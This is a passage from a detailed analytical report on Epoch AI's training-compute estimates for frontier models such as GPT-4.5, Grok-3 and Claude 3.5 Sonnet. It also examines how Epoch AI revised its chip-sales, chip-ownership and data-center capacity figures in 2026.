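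Someone with both the old and new values might still not know why Epoch AI made the change. The reason matters for the other figures in the paper because a typing error affects one record, while a new assumption about utilization could change many other hardware estimates.

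## Checking model estimates against what developers later said

An old copy of the database can show that Epoch AI changed a figure, but not whether either value was right. Checking that requires comparing the estimate with a number from the developer.

Suppose the database lists 2e25 FLOP for a model, with a Confident label, and the developer later announces that it used 5e25. The two values differ by a factor of 2.5, so the estimate was within the label's factor of 3. If the developer instead announced 8e25, the estimate would be off by a factor of 4 and would count as a miss.

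The estimate and the developer's figure have to measure the same thing. A developer that counts a multiply-and-add as one operation would announce 2.5e25 instead of 5e25, and the estimate would look more accurate than it was.

The estimate also has to be older than the developer's announcement. Epoch AI enters published totals directly into the database, so comparing an announcement with the current record may only show whether the staff copied the total correctly.

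Many developers give only hints about training compute. A remark about cost, such as "a few tens of millions of dollars", leaves the reader to guess the price per chip-hour, the number format and the utilization. An estimate based on a ratio to another model's compute is no more reliable than the figure for that model, even if the ratio is exact. These hints can show that an estimate is off by a factor of 10, but they can rarely confirm one to within a factor of 2.

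On Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP, none of the estimates for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI comes from an exact compute total published by the developer. The closest thing to a proper test of Epoch's estimates uses other companies' models.

### Epoch AI's test of benchmark imputation

Epoch AI tested benchmark imputation, which infers training compute from benchmark scores, by withholding models with known compute one at a time (leave-one-out cross-validation). It also withheld the whole Llama 3 family at once, presumably because models from one family are so alike that leaving some in would make the test too easy.

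| Withheld model | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1-405B, withheld alone | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3-8B, withheld with its family | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3-70B, withheld with its family | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 times too high |
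| Llama 3.1-405B, withheld with its family | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2 times too high |

Across all cases, the mean error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The seven errors in the table also average 2.2. Two of them are larger than the factor of 3 allowed for a Confident label, and none comes near the factor of 10 allowed for Likely.

The estimate for Llama 3.1-405B depends heavily on which other models are in the reference group. It was 2.6e25 with the smaller Llama models included and 4.6e25 without them, although the model's scores were the same both times.

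Some of the "true" values are also inexact. The 6.3e24 for Llama 3-70B comes from counting operations, but Epoch AI recorded 7.9e24 after averaging that figure with a hardware estimate. The error for this model falls from a factor of 3.2 to 2.5 if the recorded value is used instead.

Five of the seven estimates were too high, as expected for models that are more efficient than the reference group. DeepSeek-V2 is the clearest case, since its scores correspond on the curves to 4.6 times as much compute. But seven results are too few to establish a general bias, especially since four are for the Llama 3 family.

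The main limitation is that the method is meant for closed models, but the published results are all for models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have better training data or methods than Meta, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and DeepSeek. If so, imputation would tend to overestimate the compute of all the closed models, and using more benchmarks wouldn't help because the same advantage would raise every score.

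The test also covers only models up to 3.8e25 FLOP, the compute of the largest withheld model. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o is right at that limit, and its estimate for GPT-4.5 is well above it. An S-shaped curve flattens near the top, so for the strongest models a difference of a point or two in a score can change the compute estimate a lot.

### Anthropic's remarks about cost

Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6e25 FLOP to train. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said the model cost "a few $10M's to train", which provides an outside check on the estimate.

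One can convert dollars into FLOP using a rental price of about $2 per H100-hour, which Epoch AI describes as the general industry trend in an analysis of OpenAI's spending. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. One dollar rents it for half an hour, which yields about 7.1e17 FLOP at 40% utilization. A budget of $30 million would then give 2.1e25 FLOP, and $50 million would give 3.6e25, the same as the imputed value.

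This looks like a good match, but other reasonable assumptions give very different answers. A budget of $40 million at $4 an hour and 30% utilization gives only 1.1e25 FLOP. A budget of $80 million at $2 an hour and 50% utilization gives 1.4e26 if the training used 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast on an H100. Amodei's remark therefore makes it unlikely that the estimate is off by a factor of 10, but it tells us little else about the estimate's accuracy.

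Epoch AI seems to consider a lower value plausible. In its explanation for Claude Opus 4, it puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "around 1-4e25 FLOP", which would place 3.6e25 near the top of the range.

Amodei also said that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model in the training. This removes one ambiguity, because there is no compute from a bigger "teacher" model that might count toward the total.

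Epoch AI's compute estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from Anthropic's comment that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so the comment can't be used to confirm the estimate. Epoch AI converted that cost to a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP around the recorded value of 3.4e25.

Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, an article in an AI newsletter, includes a further hint from Anthropic. After the article came out, the company told its author that it would not consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 10²⁶ FLOP model. This rules out the top of Epoch AI's range, but 2 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP are both still possible.

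### Estimates that depend on other estimates

Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which doesn't quite fit Epoch AI's figures for the two models. If the 40% is exact and Inflection-2.5 used the 1.0e25 FLOP that Epoch AI recorded, GPT-4 used 2.5e25 FLOP. That is 19% more than Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25, a small difference given how uncertain that estimate is.

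The evidence about GPT-4's hardware is consistent with a training total of either 2.1e25 or 2.5e25 operations. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Running at full speed for 95 days, that many chips would perform about 6.4e25 operations. The lower total would mean 33% utilization and the higher one 39%, both of which are ordinary for a large training run.

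If OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had used 4e25 FLOP, Epoch AI would have to revise its records for both GPT-4 and Inflection-2.5. The Inflection-2.5 estimate would rise to 1.6e25 FLOP, even though Inflection AI had said nothing new. Both revisions would have the same cause, though a reader might count them as two separate errors.

Other estimates on Epoch AI's list also depend on earlier ones:

- The estimate for Mistral Large 2 draws on details of Mistral Large, whose own figure comes from press reports of its cost.
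- Epoch AI reasons that Anthropic may have scaled up Claude Sonnet 4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that Claude Opus 4 almost certainly used more compute than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

In its spending analysis, Epoch AI assumed that training OpenAI's o-series reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train their base models, which it presumed to be GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It estimated GPT-4o's training compute at 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP. If GPT-4o was o1's base model, the extra training for o1 could have taken anywhere from 1e23 to 1.5e25 FLOP, a 150-fold range.

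### Grok-3 and the figures derived from it

Epoch AI lists Grok-3 at 4.6e26 FLOP, the highest value on its list, and labels the estimate High-precision. Its staff based the estimate on the training time, the available hardware, and statements by xAI and its founder Elon Musk. A commenter on an online forum has argued for about 3e26 instead.

Much of the disagreement is about how many times more compute Grok-3 used than Grok-2. The commenter read one of xAI's charts as putting Grok-2 slightly above GPT-4, at perhaps 3e25 FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's figure for Grok-2. Someone on the xAI team said that Grok-3 used 10 times as much compute as Grok-2, which gives 3e26 FLOP. Musk said 15 times, which gives 4.5e26 FLOP, almost exactly Epoch AI's value for Grok-3. The commenter preferred the lower multiplier because Musk might have been comparing the number of chips.

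As a rough check, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization perform about 3.4e24 operations a day, so 3e26 FLOP would take 88 days and 4.6e26 would take 135. By the commenter's account, xAI had its first 100,000 chips ready in early September 2024 and finished pre-training, the main phase of training, by January 2025. The higher figure would fit that schedule only if xAI started almost immediately and kept the whole cluster busy. This slightly favors the lower figure, although better utilization or some 8-bit arithmetic would make 4.6e26 easier to reach.

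The two figures differ by a factor of 1.5, which would be unremarkable even for an estimate rated Confident. The difference matters more for Grok 4, because Epoch AI estimated that model's 246 million H100-hours from Grok-3's training resources and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. Epoch AI then used the hours to calculate that training took 310 GWh of electricity and cost $490 million. If Grok-3's resources were a third lower and everything else stayed the same, these estimates would fall to about 200 GWh and $320 million.

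The compute figure for Grok 4 is also hard to reconcile with those hours. A summary of Epoch AI's data puts it at about 5e26 FLOP. Reaching that in 246 million H100-hours would require 57% utilization at 16-bit speed, above the typical 30–50%. At 40% utilization, those hours would produce 3.5e26 FLOP, less than the figure for Grok-3. Epoch AI may have assumed faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the training. It warns that xAI's statements are "often vague" and that the estimates for Grok 4 are significantly uncertain.

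### Gemini 1.0 Ultra and GPT-4o

Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5.0e25 FLOP by combining benchmark imputation with hardware estimates. The commenter who disputed the Grok-3 figure put Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 8e25 FLOP, 1.6 times Epoch AI's figure.

One secondhand report gives 77,000 of Google's TPUv4 chips, and another gives 14 groups of 4,096, or about 57,000. The larger number is 34% higher, so the choice of report could explain more than half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The rest could come from the training time, the utilization or the weight Epoch AI gave to benchmark scores. Without a total from Google, there is no strong reason to prefer either figure.

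The dispute about GPT-4o is larger. Epoch AI lists it at 3.8e25 FLOP, but the same commenter suggested about 1e26, assuming OpenAI used 32,000 H100s for three months. Another commenter found this implausible and thought better post-training (the tuning that follows pre-training) more naturally explained GPT-4o's improvement over GPT-4.

The 1e26 figure is based on the chips that OpenAI probably had, but there is no evidence that it used all of them for this model, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate. It is also twice the top of the range in Epoch AI's spending analysis, and the staff gave the top of that range a 10% chance of being too low.

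### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In its *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI called the model its largest yet and said it had scaled up pre-training, but outsiders had to estimate by how much.

Epoch AI's list of large models puts GPT-4.5's compute at 6.4e25 FLOP, about three times its figure for GPT-4. The list groups GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and other models whose compute the staff imputed from benchmark scores.

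For its spending analysis, Epoch AI estimated the cost of training GPT-4.5 from the size of the cluster, the length of the run and the price of renting chips. It said it had more evidence about the cluster and duration than about the FLOP. Its staff based the cluster size on a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, using satellite images and an outside estimate. They thought training had probably begun in May and ended in September.

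Epoch AI gave low and high values for each input, meaning the 10th and 90th percentiles. The middle column below is the geometric mean of the two, and the last two rows follow from the inputs:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of H100s | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Training compute at 40% utilization | 1.2e26 | 2.6e26 | 5.6e26 |
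| Cost | $130 million | $390 million | $1.2 billion |

The outer columns are more extreme than they look, because the smallest cluster and the shortest run are unlikely to have occurred together. If the two inputs are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the compute has an 80% chance of being between 1.5e26 and 4.6e26.

The middle value is 4.1 times the listed 6.4e25 FLOP, and utilization can't plausibly explain the difference. The listed figure would mean that the chips achieved only 21% of their peak speed even with the smallest cluster and the shortest run, and less than 10% with the middle values.

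The hardware-based figure is more believable than the one from benchmark imputation. Interconnects also put GPT-4.5 at about ten times GPT-4's compute, or 2.1e26, by guessing that it had five times the parameters and twice the data. This is only weak support, since the guess used no numbers from OpenAI. But benchmark imputation probably gave too low a value, because Interconnects observed that the model's extra size had not produced a clear jump in measured capabilities, and a method that infers compute from scores misses compute that didn't raise them.

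The hardware evidence is also uncertain. In a discussion quoted on the web page *GPT 4.5*, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that OpenAI had to train GPT-4.5 on several clusters because no single one had enough compute. If some of those clusters were outside Goodyear, Epoch AI's chip count could be too low. But he may have meant separate buildings at the same site, and coordinating several clusters could have reduced utilization. Satellite images can show how many chips a site could hold, but not how many OpenAI used for GPT-4.5.

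The 6.4e25 figure may also be out of date. The list includes Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, but not Grok 4 or GPT-5, which came out that summer. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 30, 2025) named Grok-3 as the first model in the dataset above 1e26 FLOP. This is consistent with a lower value for GPT-4.5 but doesn't prove it, because Grok-3 came out slightly earlier.

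A revision would not appear in Epoch AI's changelog, so anyone who needs the figure should take it from the current download and read the notes. A change from 6.4e25 to 2.6e26 would be a revision by a factor of 4.1, which is too large for a Confident label but well within the range for a Likely one.

### Whether GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) makes a well-known claim for which the GPT-4.5 figure matters: that GPT-5 was the first model in its series to use less training compute than its predecessor. The article describes the exact numbers as uncertain but the decrease as very likely.

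According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model because it was under pressure to release something soon, and doing the same with a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time and experimentation.

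The claim that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 is much easier to believe if GPT-4.5 used 2.6e26 FLOP. GPT-5 could then have used almost seven times the 3.8e25 FLOP listed for GPT-4o and still have used less than GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 used only 6.4e25 FLOP, the claim would require GPT-5 to have used less than 1.7 times as much compute as GPT-4o, and the uncertainty in the estimates would be larger than that margin.

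Epoch AI's staff seem to have had a higher figure in mind when they wrote the article. They used $200 million as an illustrative cost for pre-training GPT-4.5, and said in a footnote that they expected the true cost to be slightly below the roughly $500 million for Grok 4. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, $200 million pays for 1.4e26 FLOP, while 6.4e25 FLOP would cost about $90 million. A reader who tests the claim against the list of large models is therefore probably using a number that Epoch's staff did not rely on.

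The claim also depends on what counts as training compute. Epoch AI counted only the final training run, and thought that the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. Interconnects thought it likely that OpenAI was using GPT-4.5 internally to help train other models. If GPT-5 was one of them, and its total included the compute used to train GPT-4.5, that total could not be lower than GPT-4.5's.

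### Testing the confidence labels

Epoch AI's confidence labels stand for 90% intervals, so individual cases can't show whether the labels are accurate. Testing their calibration would mean collecting many values disclosed by developers and counting how many fall outside their intervals. If the labels are accurate, about two out of 20 should.

The number of misses will vary by chance even if the labels are perfect. With 20 independent values, there is a 12% chance of no misses and a 4% chance of five or more. Five misses would therefore be fairly good evidence that the intervals are too narrow.

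A test of this size would still overlook some serious problems. If the intervals missed the true value 20% of the time, twice as often as they should, there would be only a 37% chance of seeing five or more misses. It is also hard to show that intervals are too wide. If they missed 10% of the time, as they should, it would take 29 cases for the chance of seeing no misses to fall below 5%.

Each label would need its own count. If the Confident intervals were too narrow and the Speculative ones too wide, a combined count could still match the expected two in 20, and neither fault would show. Testing all three labels with 20 values each would take 60 disclosures.

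The values would also have to be independent. If OpenAI disclosed GPT-4's compute and the estimate was wrong, counting Inflection-2.5 as a second error would exaggerate the problem.

For each model, a tester would need the estimate and label from before the developer's disclosure, and would have to confirm that the label described the compute value rather than the parameters or dataset size. Some of this information is already public. Our World in Data separates developer-reported compute values from Epoch AI's estimates. DataHub's March 2026 copy has fields for the confidence label, the estimation method, and lower and upper bounds on training compute. Where those bounds are filled in, a tester could compare the disclosed value with them as well as with the much broader label.

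A practical test would be to compare the estimates in that copy with any totals the developers have since published. This would avoid hindsight, because nobody could have adjusted the old estimates to match.

Finding enough disclosures to check the estimates against is hard. Developers that publish a compute total often publish the model's size and training data too, so checking against their totals would mostly test Confident estimates. Speculative estimates are for models from companies that disclose very little, and the few models those companies eventually discuss may not be typical. A company might be more willing to correct a badly wrong estimate than to confirm a right one, which would make the labels look less reliable than they are.

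Someone could check the Confident label faster by hiding models' published compute totals from an estimator and asking for an estimate based only on the hardware or on the model's size and data. This would extend Epoch AI's leave-one-out test to the methods behind most of its other estimates.

Nobody appears to have published a calibration test of the confidence labels. Sevilla and colleagues arrived at their factor-of-two allowance by comparing estimation methods with each other, not with disclosed values. The leave-one-out test compared estimates with known values, but it covered only benchmark imputation and did not involve the labels. The 90% in the label definitions is therefore Epoch AI's judgment of its own accuracy rather than a measured success rate.

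## Following corrections to chip, cluster and data-center estimates

Epoch AI's changelogs for chip sales, chip ownership and data centers often give the old value, the new value and the reason for a change, unlike the changelog for its models database.

### Why one assumption can move many figures

Most errors in a model record affect only that record. If Epoch AI guessed the wrong size for GLM-4, its figure for Llama 2-70B would be unaffected. But chip estimates share inputs, so one wrong assumption can affect a whole series.

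Nvidia, for example, reports its revenue from AI computing products every quarter but doesn't consistently break it down by chip. Epoch AI estimates each chip's share from Nvidia's comments to investors and then divides by an average price:

chips sold = revenue × chip's share of revenue ÷ average price

For 2024, the staff assumed that H100s and the similar H200s sold for $25,000 to $32,000, with a geometric mean of about $28,200. At that price, $1 billion of revenue corresponds to about 35,500 chips. If the true average was $25,000, the same revenue corresponds to 40,000 chips, and the estimate for every quarter of 2024 should be 13% higher.

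The staff use other methods where they lack revenue figures. For Huawei's 910C chip, they chose between analysts' estimates. Their figure of about 600,000 chips for 2025 is close to the estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis, while Bernstein estimated 350,000 and Bloomberg about 300,000. If they switched to Bernstein's estimate, their figure would fall by about 40% without any change in Huawei's production.

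Errors can also spread between datasets. Epoch AI's ownership estimates start from the sales totals, and its staff use the ownership estimates to guess which chips a data center contains. They also use the sales total to calculate what share of the world's AI computing capacity their data center records cover. Epoch AI put this share at 46% on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The staff also base their estimate of xAI's chip ownership on their analysis of its data centers. They say they avoid circular reasoning by using only the independent parts of the ownership data. Even so, similar numbers in two of these datasets shouldn't be counted as two separate pieces of evidence.

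### The revisions in one table

The table combines the written changelogs for chip sales, chip ownership and data centers, as they stood in May and June 2026, with the revisions in the automatic data center log from October 19 to November 6. The last column groups changes by the same four causes used for model records. Epoch AI doesn't classify its changes this way, so some of the classifications are judgment calls.

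| Date in 2026 | Figure | Old value | New value | Trigger | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan. 29 | TPU computing capacity | Not given | 36% higher | Expert feedback | Assumption |
| Jan. 29 | TPU units | Not given | 5.28% higher | Expert feedback | Assumption |
| Jan. 29 | H100s and H200s sold | Not given | Almost the same | Bug in the code, then a conflict with Nvidia's disclosure | Calculation error, then assumption |
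| Mar. 23 | Trainium2 units | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | Amazon's statement | Disclosure |
| Apr. 10 | Meta Prometheus, final capacity | 1.2 million H100-equivalents | 1.0 million | Industry expert | Assumption |
| Apr. 15 | Total in the ownership data | About 5% too high | About 1 million H100-equivalents lower | Mismatch with sales data | Calculation error |
| Apr. 22 | Stargate Abilene reaches 600 MW | April 1 | Late May | Oracle's post | Disclosure |
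| Apr. 22 | Abilene Buildings 7 and 8 open | July | November | Review of construction | Assumption |
| Apr. 30 | Nvidia chips smuggled into China | Left out | Included | Not given | Definition |
| Oct. 28 | Stargate Abilene, current capacity | 509,000 H100-equivalents | 764,000 | Not given | Unclear |
| Oct. 30 | QTS Cedar Rapids, projected capacity | 3,669,000 H100-equivalents | 2,251,000 | Meta named as likely owner | Assumption |
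| Nov. 6 | Huawei Horinger, current capacity | 89,000 H100-equivalents | 81,000 | Not given | Assumption |
| Nov. 6 | Huawei Wuhu, current capacity | 97,000 H100-equivalents | 53,000 | Not given | Assumption |

In June 2026, the March 23 entry was still the newest in the chip sales changelog. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page gives November 24 as the date of the latest sales data, so anyone using a current file should check for newer entries.

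### Google's TPUs

In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36%, but its estimate of the number of TPUs by only about 5%. After feedback from experts, its staff had concluded that production moves to each new TPU generation faster than they had assumed.

The number of chips didn't change much because the estimate starts from how much Google spends with Broadcom, the company that has the chips made. At the median prices in Epoch AI's model, $1 billion would buy about 370,000 of the older v5e chips at $2,700 each, or 244,000 of the newer v6e chips at $4,100. According to Google's specifications, a v6e performs about 4.7 times as many 8-bit operations per second as a v5e, so the same money buys about a third fewer chips but about three times the computing capacity.

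On its own, a faster switch to newer chips would have reduced the number of units. However, the staff also lowered the profit margin they assumed for Broadcom on sales after fiscal 2023, from 50–70% to 50–65%. At the midpoints, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to make would sell for about $2,350 instead of $2,500, so Google could buy 6% more chips for the same money. The two changes largely canceled out in the number of units, while the estimated computing power of the average TPU rose by about 29%.

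The changelog gives these changes only as percentages, so readers need an old file to recover the old totals. In the same update, the staff rearranged the sales table by calendar quarter. Some of the earlier rows followed a company's fiscal quarters, and others covered half a year or a whole year, so it is safer to compare cumulative totals between the old and new files than individual rows.

### The Nvidia price bug

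The same update fixed a bug in the code for Nvidia's chips. The code had used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than the staff intended, so it underestimated the number of chips. With the intended prices, the estimate for H100s and H200s was higher than the number Nvidia had disclosed. The staff then raised their price assumptions slightly, and the cumulative estimate ended up close to its original value.

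In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) outside China through October. Epoch AI has 4.3 million in its model, but according to its notes, the staff adjusted the model's 2024 and 2025 prices upward partly because of Huang's disclosure. This is a sensible way to get a good estimate, since Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold, but it means that the disclosure is no longer an independent test of the method.

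Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, is a better test. Huang gave a figure of 6 million, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so the comparable figure is 3 million. The model's estimate is 2.54 million, or 15% fewer. Epoch AI's staff suggest they may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or assumed too high a price for Blackwell, but they decided not to fully resolve the difference.

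This error nearly disappears in a count of all the chips. The model's total for the two generations is 6.84 million, only 2% below Huang's 7 million. The gap is larger in H100-equivalents because each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s. The model's total is then about 10.7 million, 7% below the 11.6 million that Huang's figures imply. Huang's numbers are round, so these percentages are approximate.

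### Amazon's Trainium2 chips

Amazon doesn't report a quarterly breakdown of its Trainium revenue, so Epoch AI couldn't use the method it applies to Nvidia. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) instead starts from two data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana and Mississippi. Epoch AI estimated that the sites would have about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips by January 2026 and guessed that this was roughly half of all Trainium2 chips in use, which gave a total of 2 to 3 million, with a point estimate of 2.5 million.

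On February 5, 2026, Amazon said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI changed its estimate on March 23, so the figure in its dataset remained too high by a factor of 1.8 for more than six weeks after a much better one became public.

Both original assumptions seem to have been wrong. Epoch AI now estimates that the two sites had only about 1.03 million chips at the end of 2025, because the Indiana site had about 714,000 instead of the million Amazon planned. If so, the two sites had 74% of all Trainium2 chips, not half. Overcounting the chips at the sites inflated the original estimate by a factor of 1.26, and using the wrong share inflated it by another factor of 1.42. Multiplied together, these factors account for the whole error.

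There had been some evidence for a lower number. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used chip-packaging figures to forecast that Amazon's supplier would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. The forecast now looks quite good, but You and colleagues thought at the time that it looked too low, which was reasonable if the two Anthropic sites alone had 1.3 million.

Because the staff had spread the 2.5 million over time, the correction changed every period:

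| Period | Original estimate | Revised estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 500,000 | 300,000 | −40% |
| First half of 2025 | 850,000 | 450,000 | −47% |
| Second half of 2025 | 1,150,000 | 650,000 | −43% |

The revised series may still have a problem. It implies that Amazon had received 750,000 Trainium2 chips by the middle of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that the two Anthropic sites together had 750,000 by then. That would leave no chips for Amazon's own services or for Anthropic's other capacity. Either the estimate for the sites is too high or more of the deliveries came before mid-2025 than the series implies.

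Amazon's statement is also imprecise. The company said "over" 1.4 million on its earnings call, and a chip that has "landed" could be running or just delivered. Epoch AI suggests error bars of perhaps 10%, much narrower than the original range of 2 to 3 million, which did not include the correct number.

The revision has a small effect on world totals. It removes 1.1 million Trainium2 chips, which equal about 730,000 H100s at roughly 1.5 Trainium2 chips per H100. This is less than 4% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates companies had sold in total by the end of 2025.

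### Chip ownership

To estimate who owns the chips, Epoch AI assigns shares of total sales to large owners, such as Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, and puts the remainder in a category called "Other". In April 2026, the staff found that they had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips when calculating the remainder, so these chips were counted under both Oracle and "Other". According to Epoch AI, this inflated the total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

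An outsider could have caught this error by adding up every owner's chips and comparing the total with the sales data. The same check works on a current download, but it can't show whether the staff have assigned chips to the wrong owner. For example, they estimate that Amazon and Google each accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. If Google bought less and other companies bought that much more, the total would still be correct.

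At the end of April, the staff added estimates of Nvidia chips smuggled into mainland China. The changelog doesn't give the number of chips. If they were already in Nvidia's sales figures, this would presumably move some capacity from "Other" to China without changing the total. The staff didn't update the description of the method at the same time as the data, so it still described smuggled chips as not explicitly modeled. A reader who relied on that description could easily count the smuggled chips twice.

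The dataset on chip users is newer. Epoch AI released it on September 3, 2026, and its changelog has no revisions so far.

### Data centers

Epoch AI's capacity estimate for a data center may change because Epoch AI has corrected an error or because the owner has opened a new building. An estimate of projected capacity may also change because the owner has changed its plans.

Epoch AI often starts from satellite images of a data center's cooling equipment. The staff estimate how much heat the equipment can remove and convert this into IT power, the power available for the computers. To estimate the number of chips, they divide the IT power by the power that each chip and its supporting equipment need. If they don't know which chips the site uses, they infer this from the owner and the date.

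Epoch AI's staff believe that 80% of their IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They also compared the cooling model with other evidence, such as chip counts, and its results were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the staff had tuned the model using the reference data. The comparison also covers only power, and two sites with the same power can have very different computing capacities if one has newer chips.

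In April 2026, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the final capacity of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. An industry expert familiar with the project had told Epoch AI's staff that five of the buildings were not the ones Meta had refitted with 129,000 H100s, and that the first of the site's large tents was not for AI.

By October, Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* page projected a final capacity of 1,164,000 H100-equivalents. That total includes 175,000 from six more tents due to open in 2028. Without them it would be 989,000, so the new projection doesn't mean that the April correction was wrong. The October figure is close to the first one, and a reader who compared only those two would miss both the correction and the expansion.

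Epoch AI also seems to have changed its estimates of the site's past capacity. In June 2026, its analysis included Prometheus among the data centers that had once been the world's largest by computing capacity. The October page lists Prometheus at 419,000 H100-equivalents from January to May. But Amazon's Indiana site already had about 476,000 in late December, if Epoch AI's count of its Trainium2 chips is right, and xAI's Colossus 2 reached 556,000 in April. On these numbers, Prometheus was never the largest.

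OpenAI uses the Stargate Abilene site in Texas, and Oracle owns the chips. In April 2026, a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was in operation, which Epoch AI took to mean about 300 MW for the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI had expected the site to reach 600 MW on April 1. It changed that estimate to late May and its estimate for the opening of the last two buildings from July to November.

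In late October, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the site's current power from 421 to 618 MW. These figures are for IT power, while the 600 MW in the April entry appears to be for the whole facility. The staff usually assume a facility like this needs 1.4 times its IT power, so 421 MW of IT power would mean about 590 MW in total, close to the level they had expected in May. A reader who overlooked this difference might conclude that the site had taken until October to reach 600 MW.

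### What the automatic log adds

The October and November entries come from Epoch AI's automatic log, which had 404 entries by early November 2026. The log is much more detailed than the written changelog and covers computing capacity, power, cost and chip counts. It lists changes that Epoch AI attributes to construction under "Buildout progress" and other changes to existing entries under "Revisions".

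The log gives no reasons, however, so readers have to infer them from the numbers. At Huawei's Wuhu site, the estimated computing capacity fell by 45% on November 6, while the estimated power fell by only 1%. Epoch's staff had evidently changed their minds about which chips were there. They cut the estimated number of 910C chips from 100,700 to 22,800 and added three other types, including 83,600 of Nvidia's H20, a chip with reduced performance made for the Chinese market. Five days earlier, the log had recorded an increase in Wuhu's capacity from 76,000 to 97,000 H100-equivalents because of construction.

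Epoch AI made smaller changes to its estimates for Huawei's Horinger site, lowering capacity by 9% and power by 8%. It published a report on the site the same day, so staff may have made these revisions while researching the report.

At QTS Cedar Rapids, the staff tentatively identified Meta as the owner. They then reduced the number of Nvidia's future Rubin chips in their projection from 325,400 to 196,800 and added 202,000 of the less powerful B300. The projected capacity fell by 39%, although the log shows no change in power. None of these chips have been installed yet. Some revisions don't involve capacity. At a site in Ulanqab, China, the staff changed the likely owner of the chips from VNET to ByteDance.

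The log's two categories don't cleanly separate corrections from construction. On October 28, the estimate for Abilene rose by 255,000 H100-equivalents, which the log lists as a revision. On November 1, it rose by the same amount, which the log lists as construction. Each increase is a quarter of the site's final capacity, or about two of its eight buildings. The staff had probably learned in October that two buildings had opened earlier than they thought. If so, the October revision reflected real construction and corrected only its date.

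"Buildout progress" may also include forecasts that nobody has confirmed. In early October, Epoch AI expected Prometheus to reach 770,000 H100-equivalents on November 30, based on planning documents and drone images. Epoch AI's later list of the largest sites gives the same figure. Staff may have confirmed that the new buildings had opened, or the database may have switched to the next value when the date arrived. The site's dated timeline is the best place to check, because it describes the evidence for each step.

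Estimates are more certain when the owner has disclosed the chips. For Colossus 2, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page draws on a financial filing by SpaceX, which now owns xAI. SpaceX mentions two groups of 110,000 Blackwell chips and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, these 440,000 chips account for the full estimate of 1,112,000 in August 2026. The staff still had to work out when each group started running, using satellite images and calculations of the site's cooling and power supply.

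### GPU clusters and the Certainty field

In the older GPU clusters dataset, last updated in March 2026, Epoch AI uses a field called Certainty to rate how likely it is that a cluster exists, or will exist, roughly as described. The field is easy to confuse with the confidence label in the models database, but it does not measure how far off a number might be.

The Certainty rating is most useful for rumored and planned clusters. A company might announce 100,000 chips and never install them, and an accurate conversion to H100-equivalents wouldn't fix that error. For its standard analyses, Epoch AI uses only clusters rated "Confirmed" or "Likely". It also requires that they exist or used to exist, form a single system and probably don't duplicate another record. All 482 records have a Certainty rating, but only 64 have a note explaining it.

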